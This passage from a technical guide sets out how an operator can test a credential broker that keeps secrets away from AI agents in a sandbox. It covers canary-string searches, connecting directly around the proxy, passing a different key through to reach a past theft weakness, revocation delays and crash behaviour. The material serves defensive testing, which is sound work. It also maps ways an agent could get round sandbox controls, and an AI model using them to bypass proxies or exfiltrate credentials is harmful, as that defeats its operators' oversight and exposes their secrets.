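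**Search the sandbox.** This command, run inside the sandbox, prints the name of every readable file and process environment that contains the string:

```
grep -rls "dummy-7f3c91e0" /proc/[0-9]*/environ /run /tmp "$HOME" "$PWD"
```

The search should print nothing. The operator should type the command in directly, because an agent that ran it would save the string in its session history and cause a false alarm. The search doesn't cover memory, encoded copies or Git's compressed history. It also can't find real secrets that were there before the broker; that takes a secret scanner. `ssh-add -l` should also list no keys unless the agent is meant to have them.

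The operator sends the placeholder to a second test server that the rules don't allow. A strict broker refuses the request. Infisical's default settings let the request through, but it should contain only the placeholder. The operator should then repeat the request with the proxy settings removed, to see whether a program can connect directly. Finally, the operator should send the allowed server a request with a different key. If that key arrives unchanged, the broker has the weakness that allowed the Cowork theft.

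An operator can test **revocation during a session** in two ways. If the test server stops accepting the string, the next request should fail, whatever the broker has cached. If the operator instead removes the string from the broker while the server still accepts it, the time until requests fail shows how long the broker keeps a copy. With Docker, this could be up to 55 minutes for a secret that comes from a command, or until someone recreates the sandbox for a secret that all sandboxes share. If the broker handles databases or SSH, the operator should also keep a connection open during the test, because a server may check the credential only at login.

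To test what happens when the broker stops, the operator should kill the process instead of closing it normally, so that it has no chance to clean up, as in a crash. Requests that need the credential should then fail. Whether other requests also fail depends on the design. In Infisical's enforced modes, the sandbox loses all network access. An agent that bypasses Claw Patrol's connection still has ordinary internet access, but without the credentials. If the broker had obtained a temporary credential from the service, the operator should check that it expires. Infisical revokes such credentials when it exits cleanly, so after a crash they may keep working until they expire.
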